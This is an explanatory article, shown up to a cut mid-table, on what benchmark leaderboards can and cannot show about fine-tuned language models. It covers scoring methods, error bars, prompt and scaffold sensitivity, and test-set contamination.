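# What benchmarks can and cannot show when fine-tuned language models are compared for alignment

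## What do leaderboards measure, and how are fine-tuned models compared on them?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. To generate an answer, a program picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again, repeating until the answer is complete. Developers first train the network on a very large collection of text, a stage called pretraining, which produces a base model. Base models are good at continuing documents but fairly poor as assistants. Given a question, a base model may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. So almost all the models people use are fine-tuned variants, which are base models that someone has trained further for a purpose.

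Fine-tuning a model costs much less than pretraining one, so a single openly released base model can have hundreds of fine-tuned versions. People choose among them using leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by users' votes or by scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers). These rankings mostly don't show which kind of fine-tuning produces the better-behaved model, partly because of what the tests contain and how answers are scored.

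### One base model, many variants

The simplest way to make a variant of a model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts and the answers they want, then train the model to make those answers more probable.

Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons, in which a person or another model looks at two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second network to predict these judgements, then adjust the language model so that the network scores its answers higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the second network and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program that checks the result, such as the final number in a mathematics problem or whether code passes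 its tests.

Merging requires no training. It combines the weights (the numbers that make up the network) of several variants of the same base model, position by position. The simplest method is plain averaging. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) cites many refinements, including Matena and Raffel's Fisher-weighted averaging from 2022, which counts a weight more heavily the more its model's predictions depend on it.

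Comparing two fine-tuned variants of the same base model therefore resembles a controlled experiment. The variants share an architecture and pretraining, so any difference in behavior must come from the further training. This is an advantage over comparing models from two companies, where architecture, pretraining and further training all differ at once. However, two variants usually differ in the data, method and amount of further training, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the difference. Some variants also have complicated histories. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes highly ranked models produced by more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning or merging. Even a carefully controlled comparison is informative only about the outcome it measures, so if that outcome is a physics score, the finding applies only to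 physics scores.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Alignment quality is how far a model tends to act as its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. They prefer "propensity" to "alignment" partly because the word is less loaded. An earlier paper from much the same group, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group. It will assign staff badly, although it could find the best allocation whenever those factors are absent.

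The two kinds of property also have different mathematics. In the standard model of test-taking, a system of ability θ faces a question of difficulty b, and

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and a sets how steep it is. More ability never hurts. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues replace the single threshold with an ideal band running from a lower limit b₁ to an upper limit b₂:

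P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

with A chosen so that the curve peaks at 1 in the middle of the band. One of their items offers $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance, or $500 with a 1% chance. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system takes the long shot, an overcautious one takes the sure ten, and both get it wrong. A score of correct answers would treat the two failures as the same, which is unfortunate if one of the two systems is about to manage somebody's savings.

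The team wrote easy questions, so that ability would not affect the results, and used prompts to push models from six families towards one end or the other of each tendency. Tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks not used in the estimate, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted success better than either did alone. This is decent evidence that tendencies are real and that researchers can measure them separately from capabilities. But the team induced these tendencies by prompting, and the four it studied (a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a habit of answering beyond one's knowledge) are fairly different from honesty under pressure.

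The tests are also still rough. To test 28 propensities, Romero and colleagues had one language model write items and label each with the range of tendency that should lead to the right answer. Another model then rated the items without seeing the labels. On a seven-level scale, the two models' ranges matched exactly on 30.5% of items and were within one level of each other at both ends on 83.2%.

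### The Open LLM Leaderboard

The Open LLM Leaderboard is the standard historical example. Hugging Face, whose website (the Hub) hosts openly released models and datasets, started it in 2023, and it had covered more than 11,000 models by the time the company archived it. Hugging Face's RLHF team had found it nearly impossible to reproduce other developers' published scores, because the developers gave no code and often used prompts that suited their own models. So the team gave every model the same questions in the same order.

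Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1* lists six tests. In June 2024, the company replaced them with six harder ones in a second version. The table shows both sets of tests, with scores for Yi-1.5-34B, a base model from the Chinese company 01.AI, and its official chat variant.

| Version | Test | Task | How scored | Yi-1.5-34B | Yi-1.5-34B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ARC | Grade-school science questions | Likelihood | 65.8 | 70.5 |
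| 1 | HellaSwag | Choosing the sensible continuation of a passage | Likelihood | 86.1 | 86.0 |
| 1 | MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | Likelihood | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| 1 | TruthfulQA | Avoiding falsehoods common online | Likelihood | 53.8 | 62.2 |
| 1 | Winogrande | Deciding which of two nouns fits a gap | Likelihood | 84.1 | 81.6 |
| 1 | GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics word problems | Generated text | 73.2 | 71.6 |
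| 1 | *Average* | | | 73.5 | 74.8 |
| 2 | IFEval | Following explicit instructions about format | Generated text | 28.4 | 60.7 |
| 2 | BBH | 23 mixed tasks in reasoning and language | Likelihood | 42.7 | 44.3 |
| 2 | MATH, level 5 | Hard competition problems for high schools | Generated text | 15.3 | 27.7 |
| 2 | GPQA | PhD-level biology, physics and chemistry | Likelihood | 15.4 | 15.3 |
| 2 | MuSR | Puzzles of about 1,000 words, such as murder mysteries | Likelihood | 11.2 | 13.1 |
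| 2 | MMLU-Pro | Harder MMLU with ten options per question | Likelihood | 40.7 | 39.1 |
| 2 | *Average* | | | 25.6 | 33.4 |

Hugging Face said it made the change because models had reached the human baseline on several of the old tests, some newer models showed signs of having been trained on the questions, and some of the tests contained errors.

Two of these twelve tests touch on alignment, and the other ten test knowledge and reasoning. The clearer case is TruthfulQA, which Hugging Face describes as measuring a model's "propensity" to repeat falsehoods. Version 2 replaced it with IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a news article about the overhaul, gives typical examples, such as using no capital letters or writing exactly three sections. Following instructions is part of what people want from an aligned model, but IFEval's scoring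 program checks only the format, so a response full of dangerous nonsense earns full marks if it has the three sections requested.

### How answers become points

In the "How scored" column, generated text means that the model writes an answer and a program compares it with the expected one. Likelihood means that the software reads the probability the model assigns to each listed option, without having it write an answer, and counts the question as correct if the right option has the highest probability.

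Even likelihood scoring comes in several forms. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that ran the same MMLU questions, after users noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored far lower on the leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. The benchmark's original code compared only the probabilities of the four letters A to D. A second program, from Stanford, took the most probable token in the whole vocabulary as the answer, so a model whose top choice was the word "Zygote" got no credit even if it rated the right letter above the other three. The third program, which the leaderboard used at the time, added up the log-probabilities of every token in the full text of each option. LLaMA-65B scored 0.636, 0.637 and 0.488 on the three programs, in that order, and Falcon-40B, a rival model, scored 0.558, 0.571 and 0.527. LLaMA was therefore well ahead under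 the first two methods and behind under the third, although the questions and the models' weights were the same. Hugging Face then moved the leaderboard to an updated program that matched the original code.

Version 1 also put worked examples before each question, with 25 for ARC, 10 for HellaSwag and 5 for MMLU. The examples show the expected answer format, which especially helps a base model because it has had no training in answering questions.

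Version 1 simply averaged the six raw percentages. This flattered multiple-choice tests, since a random guesser gets 50% on a two-option test and roughly nothing when it has to write out the solution to a mathematics problem. Version 2 therefore put every test on a common scale, using the formula in Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*:

normalised score = 100 × (raw score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

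Any score below chance becomes zero. For a test made of subtasks with different numbers of answer options, such as MuSR, the formula applies to each subtask before averaging. For tasks where the model generates its answer, the chance score is set at zero.

In the results that Hugging Face published, a modified Mistral-7B called Mistral-7B-v0.1-signtensors-7-over-16 answered 30.3% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. With ten options, random guessing would get 10% right, so the model's score is (0.303 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or 22.6 out of 100. Its average over the six tests is 14.1.

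Normalisation can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A scores 0 on a hard test with written answers and 52 on a hard test with two options per question, while model B scores 10 and 40. Model A leads on the raw averages, 26 to 25, but 52 and 40 are both about what guessing would produce. After normalisation, A has 0 and 4, B has 10 and 0, and B leads by 5 to 2. This seems clearly fairer, but it also changes how much each question counts. One extra percentage point of raw accuracy adds 2 points on a two-option test, 1.33 on GPQA, which has four options, and 1 on IFEval. Giving six such scores equal weight in an average is still a judgement about what matters.

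### Reading the base and its variant side by side

The Yi chat variant leads its base by 1.3 points in Hugging Face's version 1 results and by 7.7 in its version 2 results. In version 1, the whole lead comes from TruthfulQA, and the chat variant is slightly behind over the other five tests. In version 2, IFEval alone supplies about 70% of the lead and MATH most of the rest, while scores on the knowledge tests stay flat or fall slightly. It is reasonable to guess from these individual scores, though not from the averages, that fine-tuning made the model much better at following instructions, and perhaps at setting out mathematics, but left its knowledge roughly unchanged.

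The comparison is not perfectly controlled either. The chat variant was tested with a chat template, the markers that frame a text as a turn in a conversation, and the base model was tested without one. That is probably the right way to run each model, but their inputs differed slightly. Hugging Face points out that IFEval's format favours models with instruction training anyway.

Fine-tuning can also lower scores. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Meta's own fine-tuned variant, scored 4.9 on GPQA when version 2 opened, while its base model scored 19.7. Before normalisation, those scores are about 29% and 40% correct, where guessing gives 25%. Hugging Face wondered whether Meta's extensive instruction training had damaged expert knowledge. That is possible, but *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful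 manifestation, and a benchmark records only performance. The knowledge could have survived while the fine-tuned model distributed probability over the answer texts differently. Something similar may have happened on MATH, where the chat versions of some models scored considerably below their bases. Hugging Face attributed this to the chat models being exceedingly verbose on a test that accepts answers only in a very specific format, which would mean that a tendency to ramble appears on the leaderboard as weak mathematics.

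Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* defines five labels that help readers compare models of the same type: pretrained, continuously pretrained, fine-tuned on domain-specific data, chat models (which covers SFT, RLHF and DPO), and merges. These labels may be unreliable. The modified Mistral-7B above is labeled "pretrained" and listed as its own base. Two entries from one user, T-VisStar-7B-v0.1 and T-VisStar-v0.1, have identical scores to six decimal places on every test, yet one is labeled "chat" and the other "fine-tuned", and a separate column marks both as merges. Merges need particular care because their scores tend to overstate their actual performance, according to the documentation's introduction.

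### The leaderboards of late 2026

Since the Open LLM Leaderboard closed, no single ranking has had its role, and the current ones report rather different things.

Composite indexes combine many tests into one number. A prominent one is the Intelligence Index of the firm Artificial Analysis. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Most of the tests are long tasks that a model carries out with software tools, rather than multiple-choice questions. Two components, each with 5% of the weight, bear on how a model tends to behave. One is the hallucination rate, which measures how readily a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The other is a test of office workflows in which a task earns nothing if the model breaks a guardrail, meaning a condition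 that was true at the start and had to stay true. A developer who cut a model's hallucination rate from 60% to 10% would thus gain about 2.5 index points out of 100. A small gain in coding could raise the index by the same amount, even though the cut in hallucinations would greatly change how far a user can trust the model.

The index's prompts also contain instructions but no worked examples. This suits fine-tuned models, but base models would do badly, so the index is of little use for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned variant, a comparison the Open LLM Leaderboard made easy.

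Arenas rank models by votes, with users comparing answers and picking the one they like better, and so they report preference.

A third kind of leaderboard belongs to an individual benchmark. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes how a benchmark on the Hub can now host its own leaderboard, which collects scores from the models' pages. Anyone may submit a result, and a badge marks those that others can reproduce. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) notes that the best scores have passed 91% on MMLU and 94% on GSM8K, yet users report that some models with excellent scores still can't reliably browse the web or complete a task of several steps without making things up. The new system is more open and broader than the old leaderboard, but it gives up that leaderboard's main virtue, which was that one team ran every model in the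 same set-up. In the same month, the EvalEval Coalition, a group spanning several institutions, launched Every Eval Ever, a project to fix how evaluators report results, which are scattered across papers, blog posts and logs.

Hugging Face lists specialised, community-run leaderboards in *Leaderboards and Evaluations*. Its *Evaluate on the Hub* includes one that ranks speech recognition systems by word error rate and another that covers vision-language models on 31 benchmarks. A few specialised leaderboards deal with safety. Other organisations keep their questions private to make cheating harder, as Vals AI did early on with tests in finance and law.

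Choosing what to test may be the hardest part of benchmarking. "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard," writes Nathan Lambert (2026) in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, a review of the benchmarking industry.

### From answers to alignment

Arguing from a leaderboard that one variant is better aligned than another takes four steps, any of which can fail: from answers to a score, from the score to a rank, from the rank to an ability, and from the ability to alignment.

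A model's score also depends on the program that grades its answers. In version 1, Yi-1.5-34B scored 73.2 on GSM8K, but its long-context variant, Yi-1.5-34B-32K, scored 0, which pulled the variant's average almost 13 points below that of Yi-1.5-34B. The two are level on MATH in version 2. Hugging Face traced zeros of this kind, mostly among 01.AI's models, to a rule that treated a colon as the end of the answer. Yi-1.5-34B-32K was very likely solving the problems, but the program was cutting off its answers.

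Leaderboards rank models by comparing their scores, so the order depends on which tests are used and whether the gaps between scores are larger than chance variation. *Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that when Hugging Face replaced its six tests with six others, some models moved by as many as 59 places, even though their weights hadn't changed.

Inferring a model's ability from its leaderboard rank assumes that it scored well because it is good at the kind of task being tested. The model may instead have been trained on the test questions or many similar ones, or its developer may have tried dozens of variants and submitted the one that happened to score best.

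The inference from ability to alignment is the weakest, and better scoring software would not strengthen it. A model that can recognise the true statement in a list may still tell a user something false when the user plainly wants to hear it. None of the twelve tests above puts a model in a situation where it could gain by deceiving someone, or has it work unsupervised with real tools towards a goal that is hard to reach honestly. People mostly have these situations in mind when they ask whether a model is aligned.

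## Is the gap between two fine-tuned models larger than the noise?

In the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the chat variant of Yi-1.5-34B led its base model by 1.3 points. That lead may reflect a real difference between the models, but scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the weights. A different choice of test questions could have changed the scores. Most models choose their tokens partly at random, so a second run produces different answers. The seed is a number that fixes these random choices, and the temperature is a setting that controls how readily the model departs from its most probable token. The wording of the prompt and the software and hardware used to run the test also affect scores, sometimes by more than the gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

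### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool that nobody sees. The score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool, and the standard error is roughly how far such an estimate tends to land from the truth. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right,

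SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.8 points. Its 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

The formula understates the standard error when questions come in groups. MGSM, a mathematics test, includes each problem in several languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error on MGSM rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, and on a reading test with many questions per passage it tripled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

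### Comparing two variants question by question

Suppose two variants of one base model, A and B, answer the same 500 questions. A gets 80% right and B gets 78%.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 365 | 35 | 400 |
| A wrong | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Total | 390 | 110 | 500 |

The unpaired method uses only the totals and combines the two models' standard errors as √(1.79² + 1.85²), or about 2.6 points. The paired method scores each question +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these 500 scores is A's lead, 0.02, and its standard error is √((60/500 − 0.02²)/500), or about 1.5 points. A therefore leads by 2 points, give or take 3 points by the paired method and 5 by the unpaired one. Both ranges include zero, so neither method establishes that A is better.

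Pairing helps because questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, provide no evidence about which is better. Variants of one base model have mostly the same knowledge and tend to fail on the same questions, so they should disagree relatively rarely. If A alone had been right on 15 questions and B alone on 5, the lead would still be 2 points and the unpaired standard error still 2.6, but the paired standard error would be 0.9, and the lead would just pass the usual 5% significance test. Pairing helps less when the models are less closely related. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score.

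Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ at the 5% level, an evaluator needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V/δ²

questions, where V is the variance of the difference on a single question. At the rate of disagreement in the example, a true gap of 2 points calls for about 2,350 questions, or about 6,500 if the evaluator throws the pairing away. Anyone who sees only the averages has to throw it away, which is a good reason for leaderboards to publish results question by question.

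Differences in rare misbehaviour are even harder to distinguish from noise. Suppose one variant lies on 10 of 500 prompts and another on 5. The first lies twice as often, but even if the second lies only where the first does, they differ on just five prompts. If two equally honest models differed on five prompts, the same model would be the one lying on all five one time in 16.

Ranking many variants at once also raises the chance of a false finding. Six models make 15 pairs, so if all six were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce 0.75 false findings on average. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) scored six open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions and concluded that claims about their order need both question-by-question pairing of results and a correction for the number of comparisons.

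### Random answers and the temperature

Running a test again on the same questions shows how much a model's answers vary. It doesn't show whether the questions themselves were a lucky draw for that model. Wang separates the two:

total variance = variance of the model's expected score from question to question + average variance of its answers to the same question.

Averaging K answers to each question divides the last term by K and doesn't change the other. For pairs of similar models, the last term is usually larger, so averaging can reduce the noise a lot. Wang used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software bugs, to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. The better run led by 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and by 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints.

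An option that takes less compute is to set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable token. Miller advises against it, since it changes the model under test and can increase the variance between questions. It doesn't reliably remove the randomness either. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on SWE-bench Verified in two set-ups and at two temperatures, with ten runs per configuration and 60,000 attempts in all. Within a configuration, the best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the spread was no smaller at temperature zero. Rounding errors depend on how the hardware groups its calculations and can change which token the model picks, and one changed token can alter the rest of a long task. In one case, two runs of the same model matched for 93 tokens. Then one began to "search" for a piece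 of code and the other to "check" it, and only the second fixed the bug.

DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned to fix software. In R2E-Gym, the set-up its developers had used in training, it scored 34.4% and Qwen3-32B scored 23.9% when each model ran at its recommended temperature. At temperature zero, DeepSWE-preview scored lower, with 19.2% against 22.3%. These are averages of ten runs with standard deviations under 2 points, so random variation between runs can't explain the reversal. Whether the fine-tuning helped depends on the temperature, which many result tables leave out.

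Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each system, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These run counts apply only to the benchmark's 500 tasks, because they don't account for how much the scores might change with a different set of tasks.

### Retesting the reasoning models

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on fine-tuned variants of the same base models. The team first ran nine models, each with 1.5 or 7 billion weights, 20 times with different random seeds on three mathematics tests. AIME'24 has 30 problems from a US school competition, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. AMC'23 has 40 problems and MATH500 has 500.

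The team reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The 15-point figure looks too high, because a score on 30 independently answered questions can't have a true standard deviation above 9.1 points. It may be the difference between the best and worst runs. Either way, one run on AIME'24 can't distinguish models that are a few points apart. The team recommends at least ten runs on tests this small.

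Other details of the evaluation mattered nearly as much. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. Across five computing clusters, one model's AIME'24 score varied by up to 8% and another's by up to 6%, even after averaging over seeds. Two evaluation programs both gave one model 26.6%, but they gave another model 22.2% and 17.7%. Some of that gap is probably chance, since each score came from three seeds.

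Hochlehnert and colleagues then reran published models in one standard set-up, with the best settings for each. Several groups had applied reinforcement learning (RL) to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had made by SFT on reasoning written by its much larger R1. Other groups had used SFT on reasoning from larger models to improve Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives the mean and standard deviation for some of the results, over ten runs for AIME and three for MATH500. AIME'25 is the following year's competition.

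| Model | Further training | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Starting point | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS2 | RL | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 ± 0.2 |
| STILL-3 | RL | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | RL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | RL | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Starting point | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 | 77.1 ± 1.2 |
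| s1.1-7B | SFT | 19.0 ± 3.2 | 21.0 ± 5.5 | 80.8 ± 0.6 |
| OpenThinker-7B | SFT | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 26.0 ± 4.4 | 88.3 ± 1.4 |

The improvements the RL groups claimed on AIME'24 fell within the range of scores that R1-Distill-1.5B produced by itself across repeated runs. The Open-RS developers, for instance, reported gains of 10 to 15%, but the retest found no significant gain. Hochlehnert and colleagues count only DeepScaleR as a robust improvement across the tests. The SFT gains were larger and mostly carried over to AIME'25.

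That is strong evidence against several published claims, with two caveats. First, an average of ten runs varies less than a single run, so the spread of single runs is too strict a standard for it. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average has a standard error of only about 1.6, so seed luck is unlikely to explain FastCuRL's 7.6-point lead on AIME'24. Luck with the 30 problems still could, and the lead shrinks to 4.7 points on AIME'25. Second, the results don't show that SFT is better than RL in general, because the two groups started from different models. R1-Distill-1.5B had already learned from R1's reasoning, which probably left less for RL to add. When another group applied RL to the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, its MATH500 score rose from 51.7 to 73.5.

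### How prompts reorder a ranking

A leaderboard uses the same prompt format for every model, but another reasonable format might rank the models differently. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, stray spaces, paraphrases and other changes that don't affect the correct answer. A single change of this kind altered the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases. Prompt changes accounted for up to half of the variance in a model's results, although the team ran each version only once, so that share may include some random variation.

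In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 fine-tuned models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 configurations, varying the order of the options, the prompt format and the scoring method. One model, gemma4-31b, scored from 31% to 89% depending on the configuration. Four models came first in at least one configuration, including mixtral-8x7b, which was 11th in the reference configuration. But two of the four accounted for 24 of the 26 first places, usually winning by about 100 questions or more, while the other two won once each, by one question and by three. Switching between generated answers and likelihoods, the two scoring methods of the Open LLM Leaderboard, changed the results more than reordering the options did.

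Some apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from bad grading. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) cites work by Hua and colleagues, who found that crude rules for extracting answers caused much of the reported effect, and that rankings agreed across prompts once an AI judge graded the answers. Newer models may also be steadier on simple tests. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the reasoning model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with several prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 questions, those differences were not statistically significant.

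One remedy is to give every model the prompt that suits it best. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), doing so changed the ranking of six models on five of seven benchmarks. The resulting scores are arguably a better measure of what each model can do, though they are less informative about what an ordinary user will get.

### Undisclosed set-ups

On agent benchmarks, where a model works through a long task with tools, the score also depends on the scaffold (or harness), the program that gives the model its instructions and tools and controls how much of its earlier work it sees and whether it stops or tries again. In one example from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points,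 from 45.9% to 55.4%, when it moved from that scaffold to Anthropic's Claude Code.

Companies' launch tables often mix scores from different set-ups. In one week of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models with tables of rivals' scores beside their own. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, traced many of the rivals' numbers to other companies' announcements and public leaderboards. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0 in Anthropic's table and 68.3% in Meta's. On AutomationBench, it scored 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's. The companies probably used different versions, tools or budgets under the same benchmark name. Simple bias against a competitor is a poor explanation, since Meta's figure is lower on the first benchmark and far higher on the second.

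Developers' notes on their benchmark tables disclose some of how the scores were produced. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google (2026) averaged its own SWE-bench Pro scores over five runs in an internal version of its own scaffold, but took its rivals' Terminal-Bench scores from a public leaderboard. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* sets a general rule that is more generous to rivals, in which Meta reports the better of a rival's published score and Meta's own reproduction. Neither approach is a controlled comparison. The public leaderboard for DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, comes closer because, according to Epoch AI, it runs every model four times in the same scaffold and records the variation between runs.

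Even when models share a scaffold, differences in the machines they run on can change their scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model in the same scaffold scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with unlimited computing resources than with strictly enforced limits. When memory was tight, some attempts crashed while installing software, before the model had written any of its solution. Anthropic suggests treating leads under 3 points with scepticism unless the set-ups are documented and matched.

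However, small studies can exaggerate these effects. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test on 15 customer-service tasks in which changing the scaffold moved one model's score by 0.267. Rerunning another model in an unchanged set-up moved its score half as much, from 0.733 to 0.867.

### What more runs and more questions cannot fix

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks to find out which kinds of extra data would make rankings more trustworthy. For a single benchmark, they define the reliability of a ranking of models as

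σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × task)/t + σ²(model × scaffold)/s + σ²(rest)/(t·s)],

where t is the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds. The first term is the variance from lasting differences between models. The others come from models that happen to suit particular tasks, models that happen to suit particular scaffolds, and everything left over. A reliability of 1 would mean that the order held up perfectly with new tasks and scaffolds.

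Adding tasks shrinks every unwanted term except the one for scaffolds. Nine of the benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds each, so that term stayed large, and even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, each a model in a fixed scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to choosing a variant for use in the scaffold it was tested in, but a poor guide to what the fine-tuning did. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine different benchmarks raised the projected reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75.

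Error bars usually cover only the variation that the evaluator sampled, such as new answers or new questions. They don't include the variation that would come from changing a scaffold or prompt format that was held fixed, and they don't correct for bias. If one variant's training data included the test questions, or its developer reported the best of fifty attempts, further runs will only measure the inflated score more precisely.

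## Had the base model already seen the test questions?

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers, exact or reworded, in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid because most benchmarks are on the web, where developers get much of their pretraining text. Two models fine-tuned from the same base model inherit the same leaked questions, but the leak can raise their scores by different amounts because fine-tuning can change how readily a model recalls what it has memorised.

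### How test questions get into training data

The simplest way a base model can see a test during training is through an exact copy, as when a web crawler downloads a file containing the whole test. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) lists other ways, which are harder to spot. The training data may contain part of a test, test items scattered among unrelated documents, answers without their questions, paraphrases, or items with something added, such as multiple-choice options for an open question.

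Developers also derive training data from benchmarks, for instance by having a model write new solutions to a benchmark's practice problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data for Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematics models from the Chinese company Alibaba, included synthetic reasoning based on the GSM8K and MATH datasets. Alibaba acknowledged in its technical report that contamination was possible, because MATH's practice problems closely resemble its test problems. When a benchmark consists of public material, such as old software bugs, the training data may contain the answers even if it never included the benchmark itself.

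Palavalli and colleagues also tested whether it matters when test items leak into training. They took GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, and fine-tuned one copy on the test items for summarising and question answering. Other copies had extra pretraining on the test items, or on altered versions of them, and were then fine-tuned on separate examples. The copy fine-tuned on the test items did best throughout. Leaks in pretraining usually raised scores too, but mostly by no more than pretraining on similar items from outside the test. Leaks in fine-tuning data therefore seem to distort scores more, at least in a small model. Larger models memorise more of their pretraining text, so the experiment may understate how much pretraining leaks affect them.

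### Why a shared base does not cancel the leak

Suppose a base model has memorised a share m of a benchmark's questions. A variant of it gets the memorised questions right at a rate r and the others at a rate s, so

score = m·r + (1 − m)·s.

For two variants A and B of that base, m is the same, and the gap between their scores is

m(r_A − r_B) + (1 − m)(s_A − s_B).

If the base model saw test questions during training, the effect on a comparison of two fine-tuned variants cancels out only if both recall the memorised answers equally well. Suppose the base model has memorised 40% of the questions, and variants A and B each solve half of the rest. If A gets 90% of the memorised questions right and B gets 60%, A scores 66% overall and B scores 54%, a 12-point gap that comes entirely from recall.

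Differences like this could easily arise by accident. A's training might have consisted of short mathematical answers in the style of the leaked solutions, while B's consisted of long, friendly conversations. The leak can also hide a real improvement if the variant that is better at new problems is worse at recalling the leaked ones.

### Three ways to look for a leak

The most direct way to check is to search the training data. A program cuts each test question into overlapping runs of consecutive words and looks for the same runs in the training text. Palavalli and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computing, needs access to the pretraining data, and generally works only where several test items occur together. It also misses paraphrases. Yang and colleagues catch these by retrieving training passages with similar meanings and using a strong language model to check whether they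 match the test question, but this takes even more computing. Most developers of open models don't publish their pretraining data, so outsiders can't run either search.

Outsiders can instead test the model's memory. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut each question off partway, had the model continue the text with its most probable tokens, and compared the continuation with the real ending. They also checked whether the continuation contained the right answer, even though the model had been given only part of the question. The table shows how often three models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly from its first 60%. The LiveMathBench version dates from May 2025.

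| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
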